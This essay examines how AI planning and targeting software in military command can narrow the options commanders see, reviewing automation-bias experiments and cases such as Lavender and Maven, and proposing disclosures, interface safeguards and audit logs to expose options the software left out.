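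Misplaced trust in the software can worsen the narrowing effect of a short list. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. A commander may know that the river has fords but not think of them, because the software listed no plan that uses them and the commander trusts the list to be complete. This is close to an error of omission.

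Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more such errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Commanders will therefore probably look beyond short lists less often as the lists improve, although the lists will also omit fewer good options.

### Talbert's triage trap

Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, calls this kind of narrowing the "triage trap". Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, imagines a targeting screen full of buildings and heat signatures while the aircraft overhead have only minutes of fuel left. The software highlights one building, and the commander now has to approve or reject that building instead of choosing among targets. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

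1. The system determines which options appear.
2. A commander can't weigh an option that doesn't appear.
3. Doctrine lays down who may decide and how commanders delegate authority, but it assumes that they can see their options.
4. A commander can therefore keep full formal authority, and approve every strike, after the real choice has gone.

Talbert blames institutions more than software for narrowing commanders' choices. An armed force that rewards speed and treats hesitation as a fault will limit those choices, and AI lets it do so faster.

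The first premise holds if a commander sees only the software's list, but it may not hold if staff can suggest other options. When ARAKNID showed ten plans out of 100, its ranking alone determined which ten. A brigade commander also has intelligence officers, engineers and battalion commanders, any of whom might mention the ford. The premise is more likely to hold as headquarters shrink. If 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000, there are far fewer people to point out that the software has missed something.

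The second premise needs qualifying, because officers can think of some options without software. An officer who forded the same river on exercise last year will think of fording it again, even if the list omits that option. But no officer can remember every pairing of aircraft and weapons, or every building in a city, so omissions of this kind are much harder to notice. Talbert's argument is therefore more convincing for targeting than for broad schemes of manoeuvre.

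The third premise is the weakest as Talbert states it. Army planning doctrine already allows a commander who is short of time to order a single course of action, but that commander knows the options have been narrowed and can reverse the decision. Doctrine seems to assume that the commander knows when someone has cut the options down, and roughly why. If the premise is amended to say this, the conclusion still follows.

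The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn reached a similar conclusion at a congressional hearing in September 2026, saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. She argued that the person who presses the button often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* makes a similar argument about speed. Both are arguments, and neither measures how often people are unable to challenge a recommendation. Nor do they establish how much the commander loses when options are left out. If every missing option was worse than those on the screen, leaving them out did not harm the mission, but the commander is still answerable for a choice mostly determined by somebody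 else's software.

Talbert offers an episode from his own experience as an illustration, not as proof. In a training exercise, he played on the enemy side, which had an AI system watching a hotel's surveillance cameras. A role-player from the other side left through a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The system ranked that camera's feed below more confident matches elsewhere. When another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven walk. The analyst recovered the missing option because the footage still existed and a cue from outside the system had prompted the search.

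An enemy can also narrow the commander's options. Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real equipment. The side that was deceived lost about half its force. If a short list has room for ten targets and an enemy builds ten convincing decoys, the real guns may be left off the list even if the software has no faults.

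### What staffs and software leave out

Human staffs have always filtered options too, which is a serious objection to treating AI as a new kind of threat to command. The commander at the river never hears about most of the ideas that planners drop in the first hour, and a major who dislikes fords can keep one off the list as effectively as a bad map can.

A commander can question a staff about the options it rejected. If the planners say they rejected a ford because the far bank is too steep, the commander can send an engineer to measure it. Officers sometimes forget their reasons or invent better ones afterwards, so the advantage over software is one of degree. But planners who rejected the ford at least know that it was there, while software whose map omits it has no record of rejecting anything.

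Another reply is that a program shared by many units can make the same omission in all of them at once. Suppose ten brigades face similar rivers, and each has a 10% chance of overlooking its ford. If their staffs make mistakes independently, all ten will overlook their fords about once in 10 billion times, and any brigade that finds one can tell the others to look. If all ten rely on one program that has a 10% chance of leaving fords out, all ten will miss their fords 10% of the time. The average number of missed fords is one in both cases, but with the shared program the misses all happen together, and an enemy who learns of the gap can exploit it against all ten brigades.

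The difference between separate staffs and shared software is smaller in practice, because officers attend the same schools and learn the same doctrine, so their mistakes aren't independent. Shared software is also easier to correct than ten staffs, which can't all be corrected with one change. In DASH-2, a single correction would have removed most of one tool's bad recommendations.

Software may also give the commander a better list than the staff would. In an invented example, a bridge plan is best at nine crossings out of ten, and there the software's plan succeeds 80% of the time and the staff's 70%. At the tenth crossing, only the ford works well. The staff finds it and again succeeds 70% of the time, while the software offers a bridge plan with a 40% chance of success. Overall, the software averages 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%, against 70% for the staff. If somebody checks for fords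 and the commander otherwise follows the software, the average rises to 79%. Omitting the ford therefore lowers the software's average success rate by three percentage points. That would be a poor reason to give up the software, but it may well justify keeping an officer who looks for options the software missed.

A longer list may still be narrow. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, compares a human process that might identify 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. He worries that having so many targets removes a practical limit on destruction. The comparison also shows how a system can add options of only one type. All 50 entries are things to strike, and the list does not include waiting a day, capturing the person or leaving the building alone.

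Experienced commanders may not want a list, since they often settle on the first plan that a familiar situation brings to mind. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco studied fire commanders in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* and named this recognition-primed decision-making. If good commanders work this way, a screen that hides the second and third options removes little they would have used.

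However, the fire commander's one option comes from cues he or she has seen, such as the colour of the smoke, and a cue that stops fitting is a reason to think again. An option from software doesn't come from the commander's own recognition of such cues. The commander can still check the plan mentally for flaws. But if he or she accepts the first workable option, and software supplies it, the ranking method has a great deal of influence over the decision. Klein's finding therefore weakens the claim that commanders need many options, but it gives more reason to worry about who supplies the first one.

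Finally, a commander can ask for more options. This works if the commander suspects that something is missing, has time to ask, and has a system that can produce it. Repeating the request may only return the same bridge plan with a different name. According to the U.S. Air Force, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen said that some of the AI's outputs in its DASH-3 experiment were "about 80% solutions" and a solid starting point. Such a draft is more useful if planners go on to consider other ideas than if they only polish it.

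### Do people look beyond the proposal?

The most detailed evidence is more than 30 years old and comes from airline pilots. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 of them, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning program:

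- In the sketching version, the pilot drew routes on a map and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time.
- The request version added a tool that found the shortest route within the pilot's limits on turbulence and rain.
- The automatic version had both tools and also proposed a route at the start of each case.

All 30 pilots could draw their own routes, so no version took an option away. The experiment measured whether a proposal led pilots to explore fewer routes for themselves.

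On a flight from the Portland area towards Chicago, pilots who were given a route by the computer apparently explored less than those who had to sketch their own. Four of the ten pilots with the sketching version drew routes both north and south of a line of thunderstorms. None of the other 20 did, and 18 of them accepted the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storms. Only two of the sketchers chose that route, and six kept further away. Layton and colleagues attribute this to the sketchers having to pick one leg at a time on an enlarged map, where they saw how near the next leg came to the storm and began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The others mostly looked at the whole route on a national map and thought it looked fine. All these routes were reasonable, so exploring less did no harm in this case.

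In the second case, the computer's help was clearly useful. Four of the ten pilots using the sketching version flew south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the ten never looked at the wind display. With the other versions, 19 of 20 pilots took the better northern route.

The third case tested what happens when the proposal is bad. The flight ran from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily merge. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version accepted this route, as did three with the request version. One sketcher chose it without help.

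*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same experiment, states this result more dramatically, saying that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots and one. If the two designs made no difference, a split at least that uneven among five pilots would occur about 30% of the time, so the experiment suggests an effect on the final choice but does not establish it.

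The pilots who accepted the bad route hadn't simply stopped thinking. Layton and colleagues counted how many in each group of ten worked out routes in more than one general direction:

| Case | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Chicago area | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 |

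Over the four cases, the automatic group explored 22 times, the sketchers 23 times and the request group 13 times. The automatic group had a head start because the computer had already drawn one route for them. All the pilots also took the cases in the same order, so the later figures may partly reflect practice. Still, the table doesn't support the view that an automatic proposal stops people from looking, since nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group looked at another direction in the case where the proposal was bad.

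Several pilots in the automatic group compared the routes poorly. They drew the western route but rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then fell back on the computer's route without asking how reliable the forecast was there. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route to the one he had just chosen. Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label for this. They also warn that people who see several suggestions may fixate on them and miss a better route outside the set. This is effectively option narrowing, but the experiment didn't test it.

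*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that varied how many options people could choose from, and narrowing the choice helped. The 1,600 online participants played a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid of 100 tiles and the player puts out one burning tile at each step. An AI agent scores the burning tiles, and the software rescales the scores so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. A setting called ε determines how far below the best a tile can score and still be available to the player.

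Suppose four burning tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.6 and 0. Ignoring a small random adjustment, an ε of 0.1 lets the player choose between the top two, 0.5 adds the third, and 1 allows all four. Players did best with ε around 0.1. On a measure that counts the tiles that catch fire, they did about 30% better than players with a free choice and about 2% better than the AI agent playing alone.

So a short list can improve decisions when the ranking is much better than its users' own judgment, and leaving them a little choice can add something the ranking lacks. The experiment's conditions favoured the software, because the agent had trained on the same game, the rules never changed, and nobody disagreed about the aim. The players weren't firefighters, and Straitouri and colleagues call the task a toy. Players could also still see the forbidden tiles, which were faded on the screen, whereas a commander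 whose map omits a ford can't see that option.

Neither experiment hides a good option from an expert who doesn't know it is missing. A direct test would give three groups of officers the same map of the river. One group would see a list of options that includes the ford, another would see a list without it, and the third would see no list. If officers whose list left out the ford proposed it less often than officers with no list, the list would have narrowed their thinking. The size of that difference would be better evidence about Talbert's argument than studies of trust.

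### Experiments on trust and distrust

Most other experiments fix the options in advance and measure how far people follow advice. They provide evidence about automation bias and anchoring, but only indirect evidence about narrowing.

Anchoring seems to be strong even among specialists. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, both alone and with an AI estimate. In their final answers, they gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own. A pathologist who would have said 30% alone would typically end up near 40% after seeing an AI estimate of 50%. The effect appeared whether the AI's figure would have improved the answer or made it worse, and it grew stronger under time pressure. A success probability shown next to a plan could well affect a commander in a hurry in the same way.

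The timing of a recommendation may also matter. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants decided against a countdown clock whether a patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The tool's recommendation was wrong in 70 of these decisions. In 58 of them, participants had already answered when it appeared. They had answered correctly in 31 of the 58, and switched to the wrong answer in only two of those. In the other 12 decisions, participants answered after seeing the wrong recommendation, and six of their answers were right. This is weak evidence that answering before a recommendation appears protects people from being misled by it, because those who waited were probably less certain.

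*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on national security, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Overreliance on AI was greatest among people who knew a little about it, and lower among those who knew nothing or a lot.

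In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the civilians in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials.

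That last pair of figures probably overstates how much people distrust AI. Each cadet had five easy rounds with a four in nine chance of AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included advice, and the comparison covers 516. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, cadets who were already right and kept their answer were counted as rejecting correct advice. The finding about wrong advice looks sounder, though Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military. The test also had only two possible answers, friend or enemy, and both were always available, so it doesn't show how a missing option affects judgment.

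*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments, with 2,015 participants, on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports that the Israeli personnel who took part were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers. The gap was widest when the strike would do a lot of collateral damage, and more detailed information closed the gap. He found no automation bias, but he cautions that this is a single study with clear limits. One limit is surely that people who know they are in an experiment, with no lives at stake and no queue of targets, may be more careful than they would be at work.

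Other military evidence is also reason not to assume that soldiers obey machines. Surveys by Paul Lushenko, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that American military respondents trust AI in principle but are conservative about how the armed forces should use and oversee it, though such surveys measure attitudes rather than conduct. Results from the Australian Army Research Centre's realistic simulations of lethal-force decisions suggest that people sometimes disregard a tool's data entirely. In a DARPA test, one fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

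However, distrust doesn't protect anyone from option narrowing. An Israeli officer who rejects the one target on the screen avoids a doubtful strike but learns nothing about the targets the system left out. The commander at the river can distrust all three bridge plans and still not think of the ford. Evidence that soldiers are sceptical counters the critics' prediction of rubber-stamping, but it doesn't weaken Talbert's argument.

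### Patriot, Lavender and a Maven user

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Talbert writes that crews trusted the system's automated threat classifications over human observations that contradicted them. He contrasts the case with the triage trap because the crews could see the contrary cues but gave them too little weight. The shootdowns are good evidence that automation bias can be deadly when crews are under pressure, even with a rule-based system much simpler than today's, but they are not evidence of option narrowing.

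Crews can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew, under extreme stress, rejected correct output from the ship's Aegis combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner. A rule of always doubting the machine would have made things worse in that case.

Lavender is harder to judge because the basic facts are in dispute. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers and reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military replied that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that it doesn't produce a list of confirmed operatives to attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. According to an article in *JUSTICE*,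 the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, only a commander can make the final decision to use force in the Israeli military. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting in the Washington Post, think the account of reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

If the officers are right, the review was hurried. The cause could be automation bias, but could equally be workload or orders. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that an instruction to trust software too much is a failure of the organisation, not of the operator's psychology. If the military is right, people checked the names properly. Neither account describes what the reviewers couldn't see. Talbert reads the reports as a case of narrowing, because other targets, or the option of not striking, either never reached the reviewer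 or were only nominally available. He acknowledges that the case is contested and says his argument doesn't depend on it.

The explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer bears on narrowing in one respect. A confidence threshold is a rule about who appears on the list, so if commanders set it, they knowingly controlled at least part of the narrowing. But the rule that only a commander can approve force governs the last step, so it is compatible with everything in Talbert's argument.

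GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) summarises Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter who used Maven. He was sceptical of the system at first but changed his mind, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little idea why the system had flagged them. Manson also says that language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000.

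This is a second-hand account of one man's experience, and it concerns potential targets, which still had to go through further steps before a strike. The clicks don't prove that he was wrong to accept the flags, since they may all have been correct. The risk depends on the error rate, which the story doesn't include. If 99% of flags are correct and errors are independent, someone who accepts 20 in a row has about an 18% chance of accepting at least one wrong flag. If 95% are correct, the chance is about 64%.

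The targeter's work resembles the situation Talbert describes, in which a person sees one item at a time and can only accept or reject it. But a record of clicks covers only the targets he was shown. It can't show whether the system passed over a better target, or whether the targeter could have found one by searching the map himself.

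## What a system could disclose about its options and rankings

A planning program that chooses among billions of options can't list them all, and no commander could read such a list. The program can still describe the limits of the options it considers. For example, one line of text is enough to warn a commander that the program's map has no fords. A useful description of the option space lets the commander work out why a particular plan might be missing and whom to ask about it.

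Developers can produce such a description from the program's inputs, outputs and records, so the same measures work for a simple formula and for a language model whose inner workings nobody can read.

### Coverage statements and lists of constraints

A coverage statement reports what the program could represent for a given request, and how many plans it generated, removed, scored and displayed. The line about representation is usually the most valuable because it is the only one that helps the commander identify plans the program could not have produced. If it reads "river crossings: two bridges", the commander can see that the program did not consider a ford. Developers write this line once and revise it when the software or the map changes, so it takes little work. Listing what the program includes is safer than listing what it lacks, because developers don't know about every gap.

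The counts are of limited use because the share of plans tried depends on how someone counts the possible ones. Knowing when the top score last improved would help more. Schubert and colleagues tracked this over 100 runs of their search and suggest that in some cases the program could show the commander its results as they improve. If a search stops after 60 seconds and found its best plan in the 58th, another minute may find a better one. Developers can also repeat the search from different starting points. If five runs recommend five very different plans, the search probably hasn't settled.

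A list of constraints covers plans that the program generated and then removed. Simple totals for each constraint can mislead, because many plans break several constraints at once. Suppose 1,000 plans use a closed bridge and also need more fuel than the unit has. If the program checks fuel first, it will record all 1,000 as removed for lack of fuel, yet extra fuel would not make any of them feasible. A better list gives the number of plans that broke only that one constraint, and the best score among them. This takes more computing time, because the program has to score plans it would otherwise have discarded.

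That time is probably well spent, because people can check a constraint quickly. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Phoning the mechanics to ask how many helicopters can fly is much easier than planning an air evacuation.

### Different plans with nearly the same score

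Neither measure helps when the list contains several versions of one plan. Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like land use and power grids, have a method for finding plans that differ. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982) notes that a model always leaves out some issues, because they are hard to quantify or nobody has mentioned them. A problem also often has many solutions with nearly equal scores but drastically different decisions. One of them may be much better on an issue the model omits, so the paper proposes using the model to find a few good solutions that are very different from one another.

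The method has three steps:

1. Find the best score, f*.
2. Choose a tolerable loss, ε, such as 5%.
3. Among the permitted plans that score at least (1 − ε) × f*, search for the one that differs most from the plans already found. Repeat this step until there are enough plans.

*ORACLE* (2025), which applies the method to energy systems, reports that most versions differ only in how they steer each new search. Clustering, by contrast, can only group the plans that an ordinary search has found.

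Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2025) give an example in *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* where each solution has two scores, one for the aim in the model and one for a concern the model leaves out. The solution that is best on the aim scores 100 on it and 1 on the omitted concern. Another scores 99 and 100, so choosing it gives up 1% on the aim and raises the other score a hundredfold. They built the example to make this point, and real gains may be much smaller. The loss on the aim may be smaller too, since differences between near-best solutions can be considerably smaller than the uncertainty in the problem itself (*Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness*, 2025).

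Viens and colleagues note that two widely used commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX, can already return a pool of solutions instead of one. If an exhaustive search finds only one plan within the tolerance, that result is also useful because it proves that no other plan in the model comes close.

Someone still has to choose the tolerance and decide what counts as different. In the earlier evacuation example, with weights of 0.4 for success, 0.4 for safety and 0.2 for speed, the armoured vehicles (B) score 0.74, the helicopters (C) 0.73, the trucks (A) 0.68 and the night march (D) 0.62. With a tolerance of 5%, the helicopters are the only alternative to the armoured vehicles, and the night march appears only if the tolerance is above 16%. If a different departure time is enough to make an option "different", the program may offer the same convoy at five different hours.

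In *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024) say that modellers have to make this choice without knowing which trade-offs matter most in practice. They propose showing people a first set of designs, inferring their preferences from how they explore it, and then searching for more designs that match those preferences. This could backfire for a commander, because a search guided by existing preferences may again miss a plan that nobody had thought of.

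*MGA* (Brill, Flach and colleagues, 1990) reports some experimental evidence that people and software together do better when the software offers a few different alternatives than when it offers a set of similar ones.

In a more recent field test, described in *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) let 126 residents of Longyearbyen, an Arctic settlement, design its energy supply with sliders. The sliders drew on 56,050 designs that the researchers had worked out in advance. The residents consistently moved away from the cheapest design, often to cut emissions or make the supply less vulnerable. Their designs cost 81% more than the cheapest on average, but when asked directly how much extra they would accept, they gave an average of 26%. The sliders revealed concerns that a cost-minimising program would have left out, but they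 also seem to have led people to spend more than they meant to. A commander using similar sliders might give up more safety than intended.

Too many alternatives can be as unhelpful as too few. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, produced 691 energy plans for a university campus. Because such large sets can overwhelm people, they then ranked the plans by the stated preferences of eleven stakeholders. Ranking makes the set manageable, but the order again depends on how the criteria are weighted.

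### How firmly the top plan holds first place

A program that ranks plans by a weighted sum can show how far the weights can move before another plan takes over. In the evacuation, suppose speed has weight v, and success and safety split the rest equally. B's lead over C is then:

0.1 − 0.45v

B's lead disappears when v reaches about 0.22. Someone set the current weight at 0.20, and B would not rank first if they had entered 0.23. B stays ahead of the trucks at any weight for speed below 1.

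The program could also report how often each plan comes first across all possible weights. The helicopters lead for 55% of them, the armoured vehicles for 29% and the trucks for 16%. These shares aren't probabilities, because some weights are far more sensible than others, but they show the commander that B's ranking is fragile. The program could run the same check on the plans' scores. If the helicopters' chance of success is 0.73 instead of 0.70, they move into first place.

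These calculations take almost no time because they reuse scores the program already has. They expose the choices behind the ranking and can bring up plans that scored too low to be shown, but they can't reveal a plan the program never generated.

Displaying the non-dominated plans would also include balanced plans that no set of weights would rank first, but there are often too many to show. A chart of two criteria chosen by the commander, with minimum values for the others, would keep the display readable. It would still leave out the night march, which is dominated, but a search for different plans could find it if the tolerance were generous.

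### Asking "why not?"

Commanders used to questioning their staff will probably want to question the software in the same way. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people some computer-generated plans and collected 168 questions. In about 90% of the questions, people asked why the plan did one thing rather than another.

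Their system answers such a question by planning again. If a user asks why the plan doesn't use the northern road, the program adds a rule requiring that road, finds a new plan and shows the two side by side. The user can then compare what each plan requires and ask another question. The answer shows what would happen under the user's alternative, which is often what a commander wants to know, but it doesn't describe how the program reasoned.

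Krarup and colleagues tested the method with 840 randomly generated questions about standard planning problems, such as moving goods between depots. The typical question added less than four seconds to the planning time, but for 86 questions the planner found no plan within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. On the harder problems, many questions led to a better plan than the original, because an arbitrary restriction happened to steer the search towards a plan it had missed. In the most extreme case, the plan's duration fell from about 256 units to 171. A "why not" question can therefore uncover plans that the program could represent but had not generated.

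The reply should show whether the program proved that no such plan exists, found one that scores worse, or ran out of time, because only a proof rules the idea out. The question may also refer to something missing from the program's model, such as a ford. Telling the commander that the program's map contains no fords would then be more useful than any plan.

Tests on people give moderate support. In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) recruited 100 online participants for each of three planning tasks. Half could ask why a plan didn't achieve some goal, and the answer listed the goals they would have to give up to achieve it. In a delivery task and a family-logistics task, participants who could ask questions ended with significantly better plans. In a Mars rover task, the difference was small and not significant. Eifler and colleagues excluded people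 in the question group who never asked anything. Those people may have been less diligent in general, so excluding them could make the tool look better than it is.

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, tested whether people need to ask questions in their own words. Their task had 19 goals that conflicted in 224 combinations. Of 131 participants, half could type questions to a language model and half chose questions from a menu. The typing group averaged 20.8 points out of 27 and the menu group 20.5, which isn't a significant difference. People in a pilot study had struggled to think of questions, so the language model suggested some. These suggestions made up 62% of the questions the typing group asked. A commander in a hurry could probably manage with a few prepared questions, such as "What would we have to give up to use the helicopters?"

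### A second source of plans

A commander can ask why the plan doesn't use a ford only after thinking of fords. A second team or program, working on the same mission without seeing the first list of options, may list a ford the commander hadn't considered. The commander then compares the two lists.

The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many plans both have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting the marked ones in the next. Suppose the software finds 12 distinct workable plans and the staff finds five, four of which are also on the software's list. If the staff's plans are a fair sample of all workable plans, the software has found about four fifths of the total, which is therefore about 12 × 5 / 4 = 15. The two lists contain 13 distinct plans, so about two are still missing.

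This estimate assumes that the two sources are independent and that all plans are equally easy to find, and both assumptions are probably false. Shared doctrine leads officers and developers to miss the same plans, so the estimate will be too low. A second program that uses the same map will also miss the ford. Two officers with a paper map may therefore add more new plans than a second language model, though switching models adds some variety.

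The easiest check is for the staff to write down their own options before they open the software's list, then compare the two. Staff who see the software's list first may copy it, which would make any overlap meaningless. This check takes staff time, which a small headquarters may not have.

### A sample disclosure for an evacuation

Suppose the 40 civilians are waiting in four buildings, ten in each. The planner gives each group one of six routes, five kinds of transport and eight departure times. That makes 240 choices per group and 240^4, or about 3.3 billion, possible plans. The commander sees B, C and A with their scores, together with this disclosure:

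| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Transport in the model | Trucks, buses, armoured vehicles, helicopters, on foot |
| Departure times in the model | Every hour from 18:00 to 01:00 |
| Plans generated | 20,000 |
| Plans removed by constraints | 14,600 |
| Plans scored | 5,400 |
| Search | Stopped at 60 seconds; top score last improved at 31 seconds |
| Removed only by the 20-tonne limit on the east bridge | 2,900 plans, the best of which would score 0.79 |
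| Removed only by the helicopter reserve | 1,100 plans, the best of which would score 0.72 |
| Very different plan within 5% of the top score | C (helicopters), 0.73 |
| Weight at which B loses first place | Speed above 0.22 (now 0.20) |
| Age of bridge data | Three days |

Without the disclosure, the commander would probably ask the staff whether they agree with B, and they would have little to go on except the same three scores. The disclosure shows that a three-day-old bridge limit has removed a plan that would beat B by 0.05, so the commander calls the engineers to check the limit. If they repaired the bridge last night, the planner can restore that plan, which uses armoured vehicles on a shorter road and scores 0.85 for success, 0.80 for safety and 0.65 for speed. If the limit still stands, the commander has lost a few minutes and has a better reason to choose B.

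The list of transport contains no boats, although the town is on a river. The commander can ask whether there are any boats and have an officer sketch a plan by hand. The commander can also ask headquarters how soon the enemy might arrive. If the answer justifies raising the weight of speed to 0.25, the helicopters would score 0.744 and overtake B at 0.731, but the restored plan would still score highest at 0.781. The commander has no reason to call about the helicopter reserve, because its best plan scores below B.

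The search entry is reassuring because the search found nothing better in its last 29 seconds. The commander can't use the fact that the 20,000 plans are a tiny share of 3.3 billion.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a disclosure like this one on military commanders. The tests of its parts used students, office workers, online volunteers and Arctic residents, who usually had more time and never had lives at stake.

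### Safeguards in the interface

Better information is of little use if people approve the top entry without reading it. Talbert proposes several safeguards against this. The screen would show a recommendation but hide the system's confidence in it until the analyst has recorded a first judgment. Questioning a target would take no more effort than accepting it, because people will approve by default if a challenge takes five clicks and approval takes one. The person authorising a strike would first write one sentence on why the target meets the criteria now, and would wait if they couldn't think of a plain reason. Where staffing allows, different people would find the target and authorise the strike.

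An experiment on food choices supports the general idea of making people think first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants worked alone, and some immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table gives the share who picked the right ingredient to replace.

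| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion delayed or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the delay more than tripled the share of right answers, and it didn't reduce accuracy overall. But people with no AI still did much better on those questions, so the delay only partly offset the harm from the AI's errors. The three kinds of delay worked about equally well.

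These results don't quite test Talbert's proposal, because his analyst sees the recommendation immediately and waits only for the confidence score. The recommendation itself can anchor a person's judgment, so it would be safer to delay both, or to have the staff record their own options first.

Confidence scores may also be worth showing. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on house prices in which the scores helped people judge when to trust the model. Showing the score after the first judgment would keep this benefit.

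*AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three measures meant to force participants to think failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations, particularly among those who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

The written rationale is the easiest safeguard to complete without thinking. Talbert expects people to find workarounds under pressure, and warns that routine compliance could weaken the judgment he wants to protect. An officer who approves 50 targets a day may paste the same sentence 50 times. Officers would find it harder to fake answers to more specific questions, such as which rejected option came closest to being chosen and what new fact would have changed the choice. Supervisors could also search the records for repeated sentences, though officers would learn to vary the wording.

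Because none of these safeguards reveals an option the system left out, Talbert also wants doctrine to specify when software must present competing hypotheses, other targets or its uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

### What the commander needs and what the auditor needs

An auditor who investigates a bad decision months later needs far more detail than a commander can use at the time. The auditor's main source would be a decision log for replaying the recommendation. It would hold the input data with their dates, the software version, the constraints and weights, every candidate with its score or the reason for its removal, and exactly what appeared on the screen. A language model may answer differently when given the same input again, so the log should also keep its original output.

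A log of the plans the program generates needs little storage. If each plan takes two kilobytes, a request that generates 20,000 plans takes 40 megabytes, and 1,000 such requests a day take 40 gigabytes. The log can't contain plans that the program never generated, but an auditor can run the same request again with a corrected map or an extra hour of computing to look for plans the first run missed.

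The same measures can serve both people with different amounts of detail:

| Measure | For the commander, before the decision | For the auditor, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | What the model includes; whether the search was still improving | Counts at every stage |
| Constraints | The one or two that removed the best plans | Every removal and its reason |
| Weights | The smallest change that puts another plan first | Who set them, and when |
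| Alternatives | One or two very different plans | All candidates and scores |
| Second source | Any plan that only the staff found | Overlap across many missions |

Logs are useful only if someone reads them. CSET recommends that units recertify regularly and appoint responsible-AI officers, who would document system flaws and user mistakes much as safety officers report accidents. These officers could also look for patterns that a single commander would miss, such as an outdated constraint that removes good plans every week. Separate legal duties may also require some records.

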